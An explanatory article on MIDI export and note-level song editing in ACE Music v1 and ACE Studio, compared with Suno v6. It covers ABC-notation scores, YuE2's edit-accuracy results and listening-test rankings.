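# MIDI export and note-level song editing in ACE Music v1, compared with Suno v6

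## What is a MIDI file, and who makes ACE Music and Suno?

ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 are AI programs that turn a written description, with or without lyrics, into a finished song with singing and accompaniment. The Chinese company ACE makes ACE Music, and the American company Suno makes Suno. The programs differ in how a user changes a song that is nearly right. ACE Music v1 writes a score before it produces any sound, a method ACE calls Symbolic CoT, while Suno users can describe the change they want in words.

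A musician who wants to move one wrong note would usually prefer a score to a recording. Whether ACE's model writes a score and whether users can access it and export it as a MIDI file are separate questions. Both depend on the two quite different ways a computer can store music.

### Audio and notes

Audio is recorded sound, which a computer stores as a long list of numbers that trace the movement of a loudspeaker. There are commonly 44,100 numbers per second for each channel, so a three-minute stereo song has nearly 16 million. The list doesn't mark where a note begins or which instrument played it.

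Symbolic music describes which notes to play, in what order, and at what tempo. Sheet music is its historical form, according to *Music formats*, a guide from MidiTok, a software library that prepares music for AI models. To produce sound from a symbolic score, a person has to play it or a program has to turn it into audio, a step producers call rendering.

MIDI stands for Musical Instrument Digital Interface, and the MIDI file is the most common symbolic format in the music collections researchers use. According to MidiTok's *The MIDI protocol*, MIDI dates from 1983, when makers of electronic instruments needed a shared way to connect synthesizers and computers. McGill University says the file format was added to the specification in 1988, mainly to let people move their work between programs.

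A MIDI file lists notes with their pitch, timing and loudness. It can also carry the tempo, key, lyrics and track names, and each instrument usually has its own track. It contains no sound, so it is typically at least 100 times smaller than a recording of the same music, according to an estimate in ChiptuneSAK's *The MIDI Music Format*, part of the manual for a set of video-game music tools. The same file can sound like a piano or a church organ, depending on the instrument that plays it. A producer can use a MIDI file of a generated song's melody with any voice or instrument, but the file doesn't include the singer's performance.

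Producers work on such files in a digital audio workstation (DAW), the software they use to record, arrange and mix. Most DAWs show MIDI notes in a piano roll, a grid where each note is a bar, with pitch running upward and time running to the right. Note-level editing means changing the pitch, start, length or loudness of one note without changing the others. The simplest example is dragging a bar up or down to change that note's pitch.

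DAWs also handle audio, often as stems, which are audio files that each hold one part of a song, such as the vocals or the drums. Stems let a producer turn the drums down or replace the bass, but a stem is a recording and doesn't contain a list of notes.

### One chord, edited

A C major chord shows what the difference amounts to. MIDI numbers the pitches in semitones, the smallest step on a piano keyboard, and the chord consists of notes 60, 64 and 67. Lower the middle one from 64 to 63 and the chord becomes C minor, which most Western listeners hear as darker. In standard tuning, the frequency f of note number n, in hertz (vibrations per second), is:

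f = 440 × 2^((n−69)/12)

MIDI note 69 is the A that orchestras tune to, at 440 Hz. Going up twelve semitones doubles the frequency, and going down one semitone divides it by about 1.06.

| Note | MIDI number | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| C | 60 | 261.6 Hz |
| E flat (C minor) | 63 | 311.1 Hz |
| E (C major) | 64 | 329.6 Hz |
| G | 67 | 392.0 Hz |

Changing the E in the chord to E flat requires two edits inside the file. According to ChiptuneSAK, MIDI has no duration value for a note. Instead, one message starts the note, a later message ends it, and the file stores the time between messages. The E is therefore a "note on" for 64 followed by a "note off" for 64, and both numbers have to become 63. If only the first is changed, the E flat keeps sounding because no message ends it. A piano roll hides the two messages by drawing them as a single bar.

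The waiting times are in ticks, which are fractions of a beat and not of a second. A file might set 480 ticks to the quarter note, a popular choice because 480 divides evenly into both halves and thirds. The tempo sits elsewhere in the file, as the number of microseconds that a quarter note lasts. The conversion, which MajicDesigns gives for a single tick, extends to any stretch of music:

seconds = ticks × (microseconds per quarter note ÷ ticks per quarter note) ÷ 1,000,000

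If the file states no tempo, the default is 500,000 microseconds per quarter note, or 120 beats per minute. One tick then lasts 500,000 ÷ 480, or about 1,042 microseconds, and a chord of 960 ticks (two beats) lasts exactly one second. If the song is slowed to 100 beats per minute, a quarter note lasts 600,000 microseconds and the same chord lasts 1.2 seconds. The notes in the file and their pitches stay the same. The simplest way to slow down a recording, playing it back at a lower speed, also lowers every pitch.

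### The same edit in a recording

Changing the chord from C major to C minor changed two numbers in the MIDI file. If the chord existed only as audio, the same edit would have to change practically all of the 88,200 numbers in each second of stereo sound, each by a different amount.

Each of those numbers is a sum, because when three notes sound together, their vibrations add up and the recording keeps only the total. That total alone doesn't determine what went into it, so to shift the E, software has to use patterns in the frequencies to work out which part of the sound belongs to the E.

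Those patterns overlap. A note on a real instrument contains the frequency in the table plus overtones at roughly two, three, four times that frequency, and so on. The overtone at four times E's frequency is about 1,318.5 Hz, and the one at five times C's is about 1,308.1 Hz, only about 10 Hz lower. To make the chord minor, an editor must lower E's overtone to 1,244.5 Hz without moving C's, and do the same for E's other frequencies without changing the G. This example is a single clean chord, while a finished song also has drums, a voice, and echo that blurs each note into the next.

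The edit is still possible. Pitch-correction software routinely shifts single notes of a lone singing voice, where there is only one stack to follow. Stems help for the same reason, because they remove the other instruments, though a piano stem still has all three notes of the chord mixed together. Another option is to estimate the notes from the audio (transcription) and edit the estimate.

Most music generators go straight from the prompt to audio, so a user who dislikes one chord or note has little they can edit directly, according to *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026) from 量子位 (QbitAI), a Chinese technology publication. ACE addresses this by creating the score before the audio.

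### ACE and Suno

ACE, also called Timedomain (时域科技), has worked on singing synthesis, which turns MIDI notes and lyrics into vocals, since its founding in 2018, according to DoNews' *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜*. In 2019 it released a virtual-singer app that reached 200,000 daily users before outside pressure, which 量子位 does not specify, forced the company to withdraw it. Some of the users who stayed were professional musicians who made demos with the app, and ACE rebuilt it for them as ACE Studio, a desktop workstation for AI vocals and instruments. ACE began work on a base model for generating whole songs in March 2025.

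ACE also helps develop ACE-Step, a family of open models that developers can download and run themselves. ACE Studio led the project jointly with StepFun, a Chinese AI company that supplied the computing power and organised the listening evaluations, according to the acknowledgements in *ACE-Step* (2025) and its successor *ACE-Step 1.5* (2026). ACE Music is a separate product, a web-based song generator that requires no knowledge of music theory and runs on the ACE Music v1 model. Press coverage uses these names interchangeably, but ACE Music doesn't necessarily have the same features as ACE Studio.

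Suno has been the best-known name in the field since 2023. According to company figures in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, more than 100 million people have used it and over 2 million pay for it. Investors valued it at $5.4 billion in June 2026. On 9 September 2026, it announced three new models. *Introducing v6*, by co-founder and chief executive Mikey Shulman (2026), describes v6 as the flagship for paying subscribers, v6-wild as a model that gives them less predictable results, and v6-mini as a faster version open to everyone. Suno is retiring its older models. Its chief product officer told Axios that it trained v6 on licensed music from Warner and on data from its own users. Suno also has its own workstation, Suno Studio, now at version 2.0.

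### The listening test that brought ACE to notice

Few people outside the industry had heard of ACE Music before November 2026, when it topped a ranking of songs with vocals by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. 量子位 reported on 15 November that ACE Music v1 scored 1160 and Suno v6 scored 1144. DoNews gave the same scores three days later, but its article shares several nearly identical sentences with the earlier one, so it provides little independent confirmation. DoNews added that Suno v6 still led the separate ranking for instrumental music, with 1148.

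The scores come from blind votes. An evaluator hears two tracks that different models made from the same prompt and picks a favourite without knowing which model made which. Under Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, only votes from the company's own vetted evaluators count towards the rating, and evaluators must listen to at least ten seconds of each track before voting. The company adjusts all tracks towards the same loudness, because listeners tend to favour the louder of two recordings. It then fits a Bradley-Terry statistical model, which finds the ratings that best explain the votes, and rescales them to resemble the Elo ratings used in chess.

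On the standard Elo scale, the chance that a model wins a pairing depends only on the gap between the two ratings. For a gap of 16 points it is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−16/400)) ≈ 0.523

So evaluators would prefer the ACE song about 52 times in 100. Artificial Analysis calls its scale "Elo-like" and does not say whether it uses the standard Elo constant of 400, but its published margins of error are consistent with it. With thirteen models and about 3,100 votes on each, a rough calculation on the standard scale gives a margin of about 17 points, close to the 18 the company reports.

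That margin is bigger than ACE's 16-point lead. Before ACE joined the board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* rated Suno v6 at 1144, with a 95% interval from 1126 to 1162, which includes ACE's 1160. The board fixes MiniMax Music 3.0 at 1000 points and measures the other models against it, so the 18 points are the uncertainty in the gap between Suno v6 and MiniMax. The gap between ACE and Suno would be about as uncertain if ACE had a similar number of votes, and more uncertain if it had fewer. A lead of 16 points, give or take 18, is compatible with anything from a tie to ACE winning 55% of pairings. ACE is more likely ahead than behind, but the lead is too uncertain to say that it beat Suno.

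Suno v6 scored 144 points above MiniMax Music 3.0, a noticeable lead that works out to about 70 wins in 100 comparisons. It scored only 12 points above v6-mini, Suno's free model, and Artificial Analysis considered those two too close to separate, giving both a likely rank of first or second. ACE's lead over Suno v6 is also about 12 points.

All of these numbers measure which song listeners prefer. In the vocal ranking, each model writes its own lyrics, so a vote may reflect the words as much as the singing. Each model gets one track per prompt, with no second attempt or revision. The evaluator receives an MP3 file, and nobody tries to change a note in it. A generator with no editing features could therefore top this ranking, and ACE's rating would be the same if its users couldn't see a song's musical score.

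## What can a user export and edit in ACE's products?

ACE Music offers two ways to start a song, according to 量子位's hands-on test, published in November 2026. In the simpler mode, the user types what they want to hear. They can also hum a tune, play a few notes on a keyboard, or upload a picture or video for ACE Music to set to music. In custom mode, the user writes the lyrics or has an AI assistant write them, picks a style, and can set the melody and chords. Each request produces two songs, usually in under a minute. Listening is free, but downloading a song requires a paid plan.

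The melody and chord controls come closest to note editing, but according to 量子位, the user sets them before the song is generated. This helps someone who already has a tune in mind, but not someone who likes a finished song except for one note in the second verse. No one changed a note by hand in 量子位's test. The tester picked the better song from each pair and pointed out that ACE Music is fast enough to make repeated attempts painless.

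### Who can open ACE Music's score?

量子位 and DoNews call ACE Music's score editable, but they describe only AI agents editing it, meaning programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The score represents notes, beats and chords as symbols, so a language model such as Claude can read and edit it, then call ACE Music to produce the audio.

ACE's team tried this by asking Claude for a medley of Chinese pop classics from around 2000. Claude researched eight songs online, picked out their choruses, gave them a common tempo and key, and arranged the transitions. ACE Music turned the resulting 88-bar score into a five-minute recording. The score probably covered the whole medley, because at four beats to the bar, 88 bars last five minutes at about 70 beats per minute, a normal tempo for a ballad.

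ACE Music can therefore accept a score that another program wrote. Neither article mentions exporting a score as MIDI, so the claim that users can do this remains unconfirmed. It is also unclear which instruments the MIDI file would cover, whether it would include the lyrics, tempo and chords, and whether users would edit the score on a piano roll, on a staff or as text.

The biggest unknown is how much of the audio ACE Music regenerates when a user changes one note. It might regenerate a few bars or the entire song. If it regenerates the entire song, the singer could phrase every line differently.

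The format may be similar to that of a related model, M-A-P's *YuE2* (2026). ACE's chief scientist, Ruibin Yuan, led work on its predecessor, an open song generator called YuE, and YuE2's demonstration page lists ACE Studio among its institutions. YuE2 also writes a score before the audio, and the page has a button for copying that score in ABC notation, which writes music as plain text. In ABC, `CEG` means the notes C, E and G one after another. An underscore flattens the next note, so changing `CEG` to `C_EG` turns the E into E flat.

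Free programs convert ABC notation to MIDI, so if ACE Music let users copy its score as ABC, they could make a MIDI file without an export button. But YuE2 is a separate model, and ACE Music may store its scores differently.

ACE Studio does have MIDI export and note-level editing, and its manual covers both. The claim that ACE Music has them may have started as a description of ACE Studio, since press coverage mixes up the two names.

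### Changing one note in ACE Studio

In ACE Studio, which runs on macOS and Windows, the user supplies notes and lyrics and chooses a voice to sing them. The notes stay editable after the voice has sung them. The program had more than 160 AI voices and 40 AI instruments by October 2026, according to 硅星人's *融了4000万美金的AI音乐产品，做出的歌到底啥样？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication.

A producer can import notes as a MIDI file or as MusicXML, a format that sheet-music programs use, or write them from scratch. According to ACE Studio's *How to generate AI singing voice from MIDI & lyrics?*, double-clicking a singer track creates an empty clip, and users can then write notes in the view that appears below.

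Suppose the singer holds an E and the producer wants an E flat. The producer opens the clip in the piano roll and drags the note down one row with the Note Mover, the default tool. The software plays the new pitch with a piano sound, so the producer can check it before the AI voice sings it. Dragging either end of a note makes it longer or shorter. The arrow keys also move notes, and holding Shift with the up or down arrow moves them by an octave.

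ACE Studio's *Editing Notes* describes two more tools for vocals. The Note Brush draws new notes, and the Note Slicer splits an existing note to create a melisma, in which one syllable is sung over several notes. For example, a producer can make the singer fall from E to E flat on the same word by slicing the note in the middle and dragging the second half down.

Notes snap to a grid unless the user holds Ctrl (Command on a Mac) while dragging. The grid can have from 1 to 16 cells per beat, and three cells per beat give triplets. At 120 beats per minute, four cells per beat give steps of 0.125 seconds, and sixteen give steps of about 0.03 seconds. Turning off snapping is useful when a singer should come in slightly late, because a vocal that lands exactly on every grid line can sound mechanical.

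A vocal clip can hold only one melody line, so three-part harmony needs three clips. If the user drags a note so that it overlaps another, ACE Studio shortens the one on the left. If the user imports a MIDI file with overlapping notes, ACE Studio turns them into a melisma. For example, importing the C major chord from the previous section onto a singer track would produce one voice moving between the notes on a single syllable.

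Note length is also limited, to just under 20 seconds with Verse25, the voice model introduced in version 2.0. That is about ten bars of four beats at 120 beats per minute, so the limit will rarely matter.

Editing an instrument works much the same way, though the separate *Editing Notes* page for instruments lists only the Note Mover and the Note Brush. Moving a note plays a preview of the instrument instead of a piano. According to *ACE Studio 2*, Walden's (2026) review for a music technology magazine, the first AI instruments were ones that mostly play a single line, such as violin, trumpet and saxophone.

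### Chords and tempo

Changing a song's chords takes more work than changing one note. ACE Studio has a Chord Track for laying out a chord sequence, but in the version Walden tested, it only triggered a simple piano part. Changing C major to C minor on that track didn't change the vocals or the other instruments. The producer had to find each E that now clashed and lower it by hand.

The piano roll makes this easier by highlighting the rows that belong to the current chord. Over C minor, it would highlight E flat but not E. The user can also hide the rows outside the chord or the scale.

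When Walden changed the tempo, ACE Studio adjusted the MIDI parts to follow but didn't stretch the audio clips. If a project has an AI vocal over a recorded backing track and the producer slows it from 120 to 100 beats per minute, a four-beat bar of the vocal grows from 2 seconds to 2.4. A bar of the backing track still takes 2 seconds, so after five bars the vocal is a full bar behind. ACE may have changed this since the review appeared in March 2026.

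### Lyrics, pronunciation and pitch curves

In ACE Studio, each vocal note also has a lyric. The user can edit the lyrics line by line or open a lyrics editor window to change them all together, according to ACE Studio's *Song Writing*.

ACE Studio then translates the words into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. If a word has more than one pronunciation, such as "read", which can rhyme with "seed" or "bed", ACE Studio chooses one automatically. It shows the phonemes just above the notes, where the user can change them. According to Arranger For Hire, a website that explains the process for arrangers, users will inevitably change some as they edit.

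Vocal pitch needs a second layer of editing because singers don't hold one exact frequency. They slide into a note, waver around it (vibrato) and often let the pitch fall at the end. A single MIDI note number can't describe this, so vocal software uses a pitch curve, a line that traces the pitch over time. If vibrato swings half a semitone either side of the E above middle C, the voice moves between about 320 and 339 hertz, while the piano roll still shows one straight bar.

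ACE Studio uses the chosen voice model to add these details to the performance, and the user can adjust them. The ACE Studio website lists pitch bends and vibrato among the controls. A producer can, for example, narrow the vibrato without moving any notes.

Verse25 has four more settings, which Walden lists as Power, Soft, Breathy and Chest, along with an option to add breath noise. The user can vary them over time so that, for instance, the singer starts a line softly and finishes it at full strength.

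### Rendering the edited part

The piano preview only confirms the pitch. To hear the singer perform the new note, the user has to wait for ACE Studio to render the vocal again from the notes, lyrics and settings. According to the company's website, most vocals take a few seconds, or slightly more for long passages. Rendering originally ran on ACE's servers and needed an internet connection, but Walden reports that version 2 can also render on the user's computer, if it is powerful enough, in a mode called Turbo.

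Each part has its own track, so rendering the vocal again doesn't regenerate the drums or the guitar. The user can also render the same notes with a different singer. All of this requires the part to exist as notes, which isn't true of every song that reaches ACE Studio.

### What ACE Studio exports

ACE Studio's File menu has an Export MIDI command. According to ACE Studio's *Export Files*, the user selects music and saves it as a standard MIDI file or as ufdata, a format singing programs use to exchange projects. They can choose whether to include the lyrics and phonemes, and whether to save all the tracks in one file or each separately.

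A MIDI export from ACE Studio can keep a vocal's melody and lyrics. The manual doesn't list pitch curves among the file's contents, so a producer who has edited the vibrato may want to export the audio too.

The user can export audio as a whole mix or as a stem for each track. They can also leave out the vocal effects, which is useful for a producer who plans to add their own echo.

### Turning recordings into notes

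ACE Studio's Vocal to MIDI tool converts a recording of singing into a clip with notes and a lyric on each note, so users don't have to draw the melody with a mouse. They start it by dragging the recording onto a singer track, or from a button or menu in the audio editor, according to ACE Studio's *Vocal to MIDI*.

A songwriter can hum a tune over some chords, convert it to MIDI, correct the notes in the piano roll, and have an AI voice sing the result. Walden found the tool very efficient with a clean recording without harmonies, reverb or delay, though the notes might still need some editing. He also used it to write instrumental parts by singing an impression of a trumpet or violin, converting that to MIDI, and giving the notes to the matching AI instrument.

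The same tool works on a finished song, but ACE Studio must first separate the voice from the accompaniment. It then estimates the notes and words from the isolated vocal. The user gets an editable vocal clip and an instrumental track. ACE Studio's *Edit Vocal from a Mixed Track* warns that the words may not match the original exactly, though they should sound similar. ACE also advertises an Audio to MIDI tool that prepares notes for its AI instruments.

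The software estimates these notes, so if it mistakes an E for an F, the new singer will sing the F. Because ACE Studio builds a new vocal from the notes, fixing one word of a recording this way replaces the original performance of the whole converted passage with an AI one.

### Connecting ACE Studio to a DAW

Most producers will want to finish a song outside ACE Studio. Its mixing tools are basic, and it couldn't load third-party plug-ins (add-on effects and instruments) when Walden reviewed it. ACE's own plug-in, ACE Bridge, links ACE Studio to a producer's DAW. It comes in the three main plug-in formats (VST3, AU and AAX), so it works with most major DAWs on Mac and Windows.

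With ACE Bridge, a producer can play ACE's voices and instruments from MIDI in the DAW and automate their settings. ACE Studio and the DAW can also share playback and tempo through ARA, a standard that gives a plug-in closer access to the DAW's timeline. When the producer presses play in the DAW, ACE Studio starts from the same bar and stays in time with the other tracks.

The alternative is to export audio and import it into the DAW. An earlier Sound On Sound review called this the most obvious approach when using ACE Studio by itself. It works well until someone wants to change a note, because the producer then has to edit it in ACE Studio and export the vocal again.

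### Does an ACE Music song keep its notes in ACE Studio?

None of the coverage or manual pages cited here describes moving a song as notes from ACE's generator, which writes scores, to its workstation, which edits notes. ACE Studio's handling of its own generated songs suggests that this can't be assumed to work, even though ACE owns both products.

ACE Studio has a built-in song generator called Inspire Me. According to ACE Studio's *Inspire Me*, the user downloads the finished track as audio and drags it into the project. Walden saw this as the gap in the software. The generated vocal was part of the audio and didn't use ACE Studio's own voice engine, so he couldn't edit its melody as he could with other vocals, and he wished ACE would offer the vocal as MIDI instead. His review came eight months before the reports on ACE Music v1, which don't mention any change.

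ACE's Generative Kits are ready-made projects that users can download. The song kits generally include a vocal with fully editable notes, so users can swap the singer and rewrite the melody, but the backing track is an audio recording.

| What the user brings into ACE Studio | How it arrives | Which notes they can edit |
|---|---|---|
| MIDI or MusicXML file | Notes | All of them, immediately |
| Recording of one singer | Audio | The melody, after Vocal to MIDI |
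| Finished song | Audio | The vocal melody, after separation and conversion |
| Song from Inspire Me | Audio | The vocal melody, after separation and conversion |
| Song from a Generative Kit | Vocal as notes, backing as audio | The vocal melody, immediately |

Software would have to transcribe a song downloaded from ACE Music as audio, as it would any other finished song. It would have to estimate notes that ACE Music had already written down, and could get some wrong. Copying the original score would avoid those errors, if ACE gave users access to it.

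An AI agent might also make it possible to edit an ACE Music song's notes in ACE Studio. 硅星人 reports that agents such as Codex and Claude Code can work directly on ACE Studio projects, and 量子位 describes Claude writing scores for ACE Music. An agent that wrote the score itself could keep a copy, convert it to MIDI, and load it into ACE Studio. That would preserve the notes the agent wrote, but the user would still need to choose new voices and instruments for them. The MIDI would also lack anything ACE Music added while turning the score into audio.

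### ACE's use of editing records

With users' permission, ACE records what the AI generated in ACE Studio, what the user kept, deleted or changed, and which version they finally chose. According to 硅星人, ACE uses these records to train its own music model, which the article calls ACEx.

If a producer lowers an E to E flat, the editing record has both notes and shows which one the producer preferred. The exported track has only the E flat, so a model that trains on it can't learn that a professional heard the E and rejected it.

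ACE told 量子位 that it had collected more than 3 million such records by September 2026. It is unclear how much editing one record covers. It could be an entire session or a few changes to one line, so the total is a poor guide to how many songs or hours of work ACE has to learn from.

硅星人 describes a second collection of about 500,000 sets of preferences. Inspire Me gives the user two songs for each request, and ACE looks at which one they prefer. It filters the results using signs of genuine interest, such as listening time, the number of editing steps, and whether the user released the song.

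In January 2026, ACE told customers on the ACE Studio website that their audio, lyrics, recordings and custom voices were private and that it would never use them to train "unrelated models". The promise doesn't mention editing records or make clear whether ACE considers its song generator a related model.

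## How does writing a score before the audio make notes editable?

Many song generators turn the prompt into compressed audio codes and then turn the codes into sound, without ever producing a list of notes. YuE, the open generator that preceded YuE2, works this way. It predicts codes one at a time from the lyrics and a style description, and *YuE* reports songs of up to five minutes.

The codes are numbers, so a user could in theory edit them, but that wouldn't help them change a note. In YuE2, which uses similar codes, each code covers 40 milliseconds of the whole song and has one of 32,768 possible values. If the singer holds an E for half a second, 12 or 13 codes cover it, and those codes also cover the drums and guitar. No single code stands for the E, so the user has no code to change to E flat.

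The other design puts a symbolic score between the prompt and the audio. The E is then a letter in a text file that anyone with access can change. Changing only that note in the finished song is harder.

### Symbolic CoT, step by step

"CoT" stands for chain of thought, a technique in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. In ACE's version, the intermediate step is the score, which ACE Music writes from the prompt and any lyrics. The score can then be edited before ACE Music generates the audio. DoNews mentions agents based on GPT and Claude making these edits.

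Other developers had already tried versions of this method, although 量子位 presents it as ACE's own invention. M-A-P, the research group behind YuE2, points to Seed-Music, a 2024 system that turned lead sheets (melodies with chord names written above them) into songs. BACH, from 2025, also wrote a score first, but needed separate software to produce the singing and accompaniment.

ACE's press coverage doesn't explain how the last step works, so the best published guide to it is YuE2, released in September 2026. ACE's chief scientist, Ruibin Yuan, led YuE2, and he and two other contributors list ACE Studio as an affiliation. These ties don't establish that ACE Music v1 is YuE2, so YuE2's test results may not apply to it.

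### What YuE2 writes down

YuE2 makes a song in three stages. It writes a score in ABC notation, expands the score into 25 music codes per second, and then generates the fine acoustic detail, which a decoder turns into stereo sound. M-A-P summarises the process in one equation:

p(s, c, z | y) = p(s, c | y) × p(z | y, s, c)

Here y is the prompt and lyrics, s is the score, c is the music codes and z is the acoustic detail. The first term on the right covers the score and codes, which YuE2 writes from left to right, so each symbol depends on the ones before it. The second term covers the acoustic detail, which YuE2 generates for the whole song at once. The codes and acoustic detail both depend on the score because it comes first.

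The score is a lead sheet that gives the tempo, metre, key, sections and chords, along with a vocal melody and an instrumental melody. It has no drum part and no written-out bass or guitar part. YuE2 adds those in the later stages, and they never exist as notes.

This limits both editing and export. A user could fix a wrong note in the chorus but not a clumsy drum fill, because the score has no symbol for the fill. A MIDI file made from the score would contain two melody lines and perhaps some block chords. That would be useful for replacing the singer, but it would lack most of a full arrangement. ACE Music's score might contain more parts.

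*Music Circuit* (2026), a study of how style works inside music generators, notes that YuE2's style tags can affect all three stages, including the score. Changing "pop" to "jazz" and regenerating could therefore change the tune. To keep the tune, the user has to supply the existing score along with the new style.

### Changing one note in ABC

Here is one bar in C major, with four quarter notes:

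```
X:1
M:4/4
L:1/4
Q:1/4=120
K:C
"C" C E G E |
```

The first line numbers the tune. The next four set the metre, the default note length, the tempo and the key. In the last line, `"C"` is the chord, the letters after it are the melody, and the vertical line ends the bar.

To change only the first E to E flat, a producer or an agent editing the score has to write `C _E G =E`. The underscore flattens the first E, and the equals sign makes the second one natural. Without the equals sign, both Es would be lowered, because a flat in standard ABC lasts until the end of the bar, as it does in printed music.

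The chord is a separate symbol, so after the edit the singer has an E flat while the accompaniment is still in C major, which contains an E natural. That clash is common in blues and may be what the producer wants. If the bar should be in C minor, the producer also changes `"C"` to `"Cm"` and leaves both Es flat.

At 120 beats per minute the edited note lasts half a second. YuE2 nevertheless keeps only the score and generates everything else again. For a three-minute song, that means:

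| Stage | Amount in three minutes | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Score | One short text | Same text with the new symbols |
| Music codes | 4,500 | All new |
| Acoustic detail | 288,000 numbers | All new |
| Stereo audio | About 17 million numbers | All new |

The new codes can differ from the old ones anywhere in the song. YuE2 receives the whole score before it produces the first code, so an edit in the second verse can affect the introduction. It also picks each code partly at random from the likely options, and each choice influences the ones that follow, so a different code in bar 9 can lead to a different guitar part in bar 30.

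### Does the audio match the score?

An editable score is only useful if the sung notes match it. M-A-P tested this by having YuE2 write two scores for each of 192 prompts and render them as audio. The researchers then transcribed the recordings with their own software, had music experts correct the transcriptions, and compared the results with the scores.

They measured melody and chords by counting how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one sequence into the other:

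similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer sequence)

A value of 1 means a perfect match. For comparison, they also checked each score against a recording of the other score for the same prompt, and against a recording that YuE2 made without a score.

| Measure | Recording of this score | Recording of the other score | Recording made without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melody | 0.946 | 0.216 | 0.206 |
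| Chords | 0.925 | 0.247 | 0.190 |
| Vocal rhythm | 0.940 | 0.612 | 0.588 |
| Exact key | 0.931 | 0.300 | 0.223 |
| Tempo within 8% | 0.987 | 0.681 | 0.537 |

The audio matches the score, and the shared prompt and lyrics alone don't explain the match. A melody score of 0.946 still means about 16 differences in a song with 300 vocal notes. Some of these differences may be transcription errors that the experts missed.

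The chord measure compares only the root and basic type of each chord, such as major or minor, so C major and C major seventh count as the same. That is probably good enough for a pop song, but the result doesn't show whether YuE2 will play a seventh that a jazz arranger adds to a chord.

A producer who wants to put a MIDI version of the score next to the audio in a DAW should expect to slide the MIDI into place first. Section starts agreed well with the score (0.87) once the researchers shifted the whole song by a single amount to line it up, but agreement was only 0.54 without the shift. Part of that gap comes from how the software located the first beat.

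### Does an edit change only what it should?

M-A-P also edited the scores and rendered them again, producing 3,844 recordings, including unedited versions for comparison. The melody edits raised the vocal by two scale steps in up to four bars of the first chorus, so in C major an E became a G. The rhythm edits swapped the lengths of neighbouring quarter and eighth notes.

| Edit | What counted as success | Score out of 100 |
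|---|---|---|
| Melody | The exact new pitch | 84.2 |
| Chords | The new root and basic chord type | 79.5 |
| Rhythm | The note starts within an eighth of a beat of the new position | 73.4 |
| Key | The new key, with partial credit for related keys | 90.6 |
| Tempo | Within 4%, also accepting half, double, a third or triple the tempo | 95.7 |

In these measurements, about one in six edited pitches didn't come out as written. Some of the misses are probably notes that the measurement failed to find. That effect can be large. In the rhythm test, accuracy rose from 73% to 91% when the researchers counted only the notes they could match confidently. Even plain MIDI renderings of the edited rhythm, which should have been exactly right, scored only 94%.

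The tempo figure, by contrast, needs a downward correction. It falls from 95.7% to 75.9% when only the written tempo counts as a match, and not its multiples. The true figure is probably between the two, because beat-tracking software often mistakes a tempo for half or double its value.

None of the five edits quite matches the one a producer would make to fix a wrong note. Moving a chorus up two scale steps keeps it in key, and the new notes occur together in a phrase. A single E flat in a C major song is outside the key and only a semitone from the note YuE2 would be more likely to produce there. That edit may be harder to get right, but the 84% figure doesn't show whether it is.

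After a melody edit, 93.1% of the unedited melody and 94.1% of the harmony still matched the original score. YuE2's recordings don't match even an unedited score perfectly, so the edit probably didn't cause most of the mismatch.

But agreement with the score doesn't mean that the recording stayed the same, since two different singers could both match the same melody perfectly. After melody edits, the new recordings were about as good as the old ones, with an average quality rating of 6.72 compared with 6.70 before, and about as many lyric errors. M-A-P didn't measure whether they also kept the same voice, drum pattern or mix.

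Rendering the score again to fix a missed note produces a new performance, and the singer may sound different. The score doesn't specify the singer's tone, and the style description may be as brief as "female vocal, warm", which fits many voices. The score also doesn't preserve details such as the singer's voice breaking on the last word of the chorus, even if the user wants to keep them.

ACE Studio avoids much of this problem because the user picks a specific AI voice and each part has its own track. If ACE Music renders songs the way YuE2 does, changing a note there would be more like re-recording the whole song, so other details of the performance could change too.

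### Making a cover from a score

YuE2 can also render a score that it didn't write. To make a cover, a separate program called SheetSage2 estimates the melody and chords of an existing recording, and YuE2 renders them in a new style. The user could edit the score between these two steps, for example to correct a note that SheetSage2 got wrong.

M-A-P tried this on 948 songs that weren't in YuE2's training data. To test whether the covers were still recognisable, it used software that searches 10,546 recordings for other performances of the same song. The top result was correct for 71.3% of covers made with the full score, 67.3% of those made without the chords, and 0.3% of those made with the same lyrics but no score. At least for this software, the melody is most of what makes a song recognisable.

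Following the score lowered the music's quality on one measure, however. An automatic musicality rating was 5.10 with the full score, 5.49 without the chords and 5.69 without any score. The test deliberately asked for contrasting styles, and a chord sequence from a folk ballad may not suit a dance track. A user who changes a song's style may therefore want to rewrite some of its chords too.

### Does writing a score improve the song?

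YuE2 seems to make better songs when it writes its own score first. M-A-P generated songs from the same prompts with and without a score, and experts compared them without knowing which was which. They preferred the song with a score in 49.3% of 211 judgments and the song without one in 34.6%, and called the rest ties. They also preferred the melodies and chord progressions of the songs with a score. Since the same model made both versions, this is fairly good evidence that the score itself helped.

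The comparison with Suno is less clear. M-A-P ran its own benchmark of 192 prompts, about half in English and half in Chinese. It scored the songs with SongBench, an automatic evaluator that averages seven ratings, including those for melody, mixing and vocals.

| System | Songs to choose from per prompt | SongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| YuE2, best of eight | 8 | 6.9632 |
| Suno v5 | 2 | 6.8721 |
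| YuE2 | 2 | 6.7316 |
| Suno v6 | 2 | 6.5562 |

YuE2's top score depends on having more songs to choose from. It had eight per prompt, while Suno had two, and the selection relied mainly on SongBench's musicality rating, which is one of the seven ratings in the average. With two songs each, Suno v5 scores higher than YuE2.

YuE2 beats Suno v6 on SongBench even with two songs, but human experts preferred Suno v6 to YuE2's best of eight by 59.3% to 31.6%. They were almost evenly split between YuE2's best of eight and Suno v5. SongBench rates v6 below v5, so it seems not to measure what the experts liked about v6. M-A-P treats the listening results as the main evidence.

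The experts were nearly split between Suno v6 and YuE2's best of eight on audio quality. On musicality, which covers melody, harmony and how the song develops, they preferred Suno v6 by 60.0% to 29.5%, even though a written score ought to help most there. Writing a score improved YuE2's songs, but it didn't make them better composed than Suno's.

### ACE-Step 1.5 plans the song without writing notes

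A model can plan a song before generating the audio without giving the user any notes to edit. In the open model ACE-Step 1.5, a language model expands a short request into a plan, and a second model generates audio from that plan. According to *ACE-Step 1.5*, the plan contains the lyrics, a written description of the music, and settings such as length, tempo, key and time signature. M-A-P says it also includes the song's structure.

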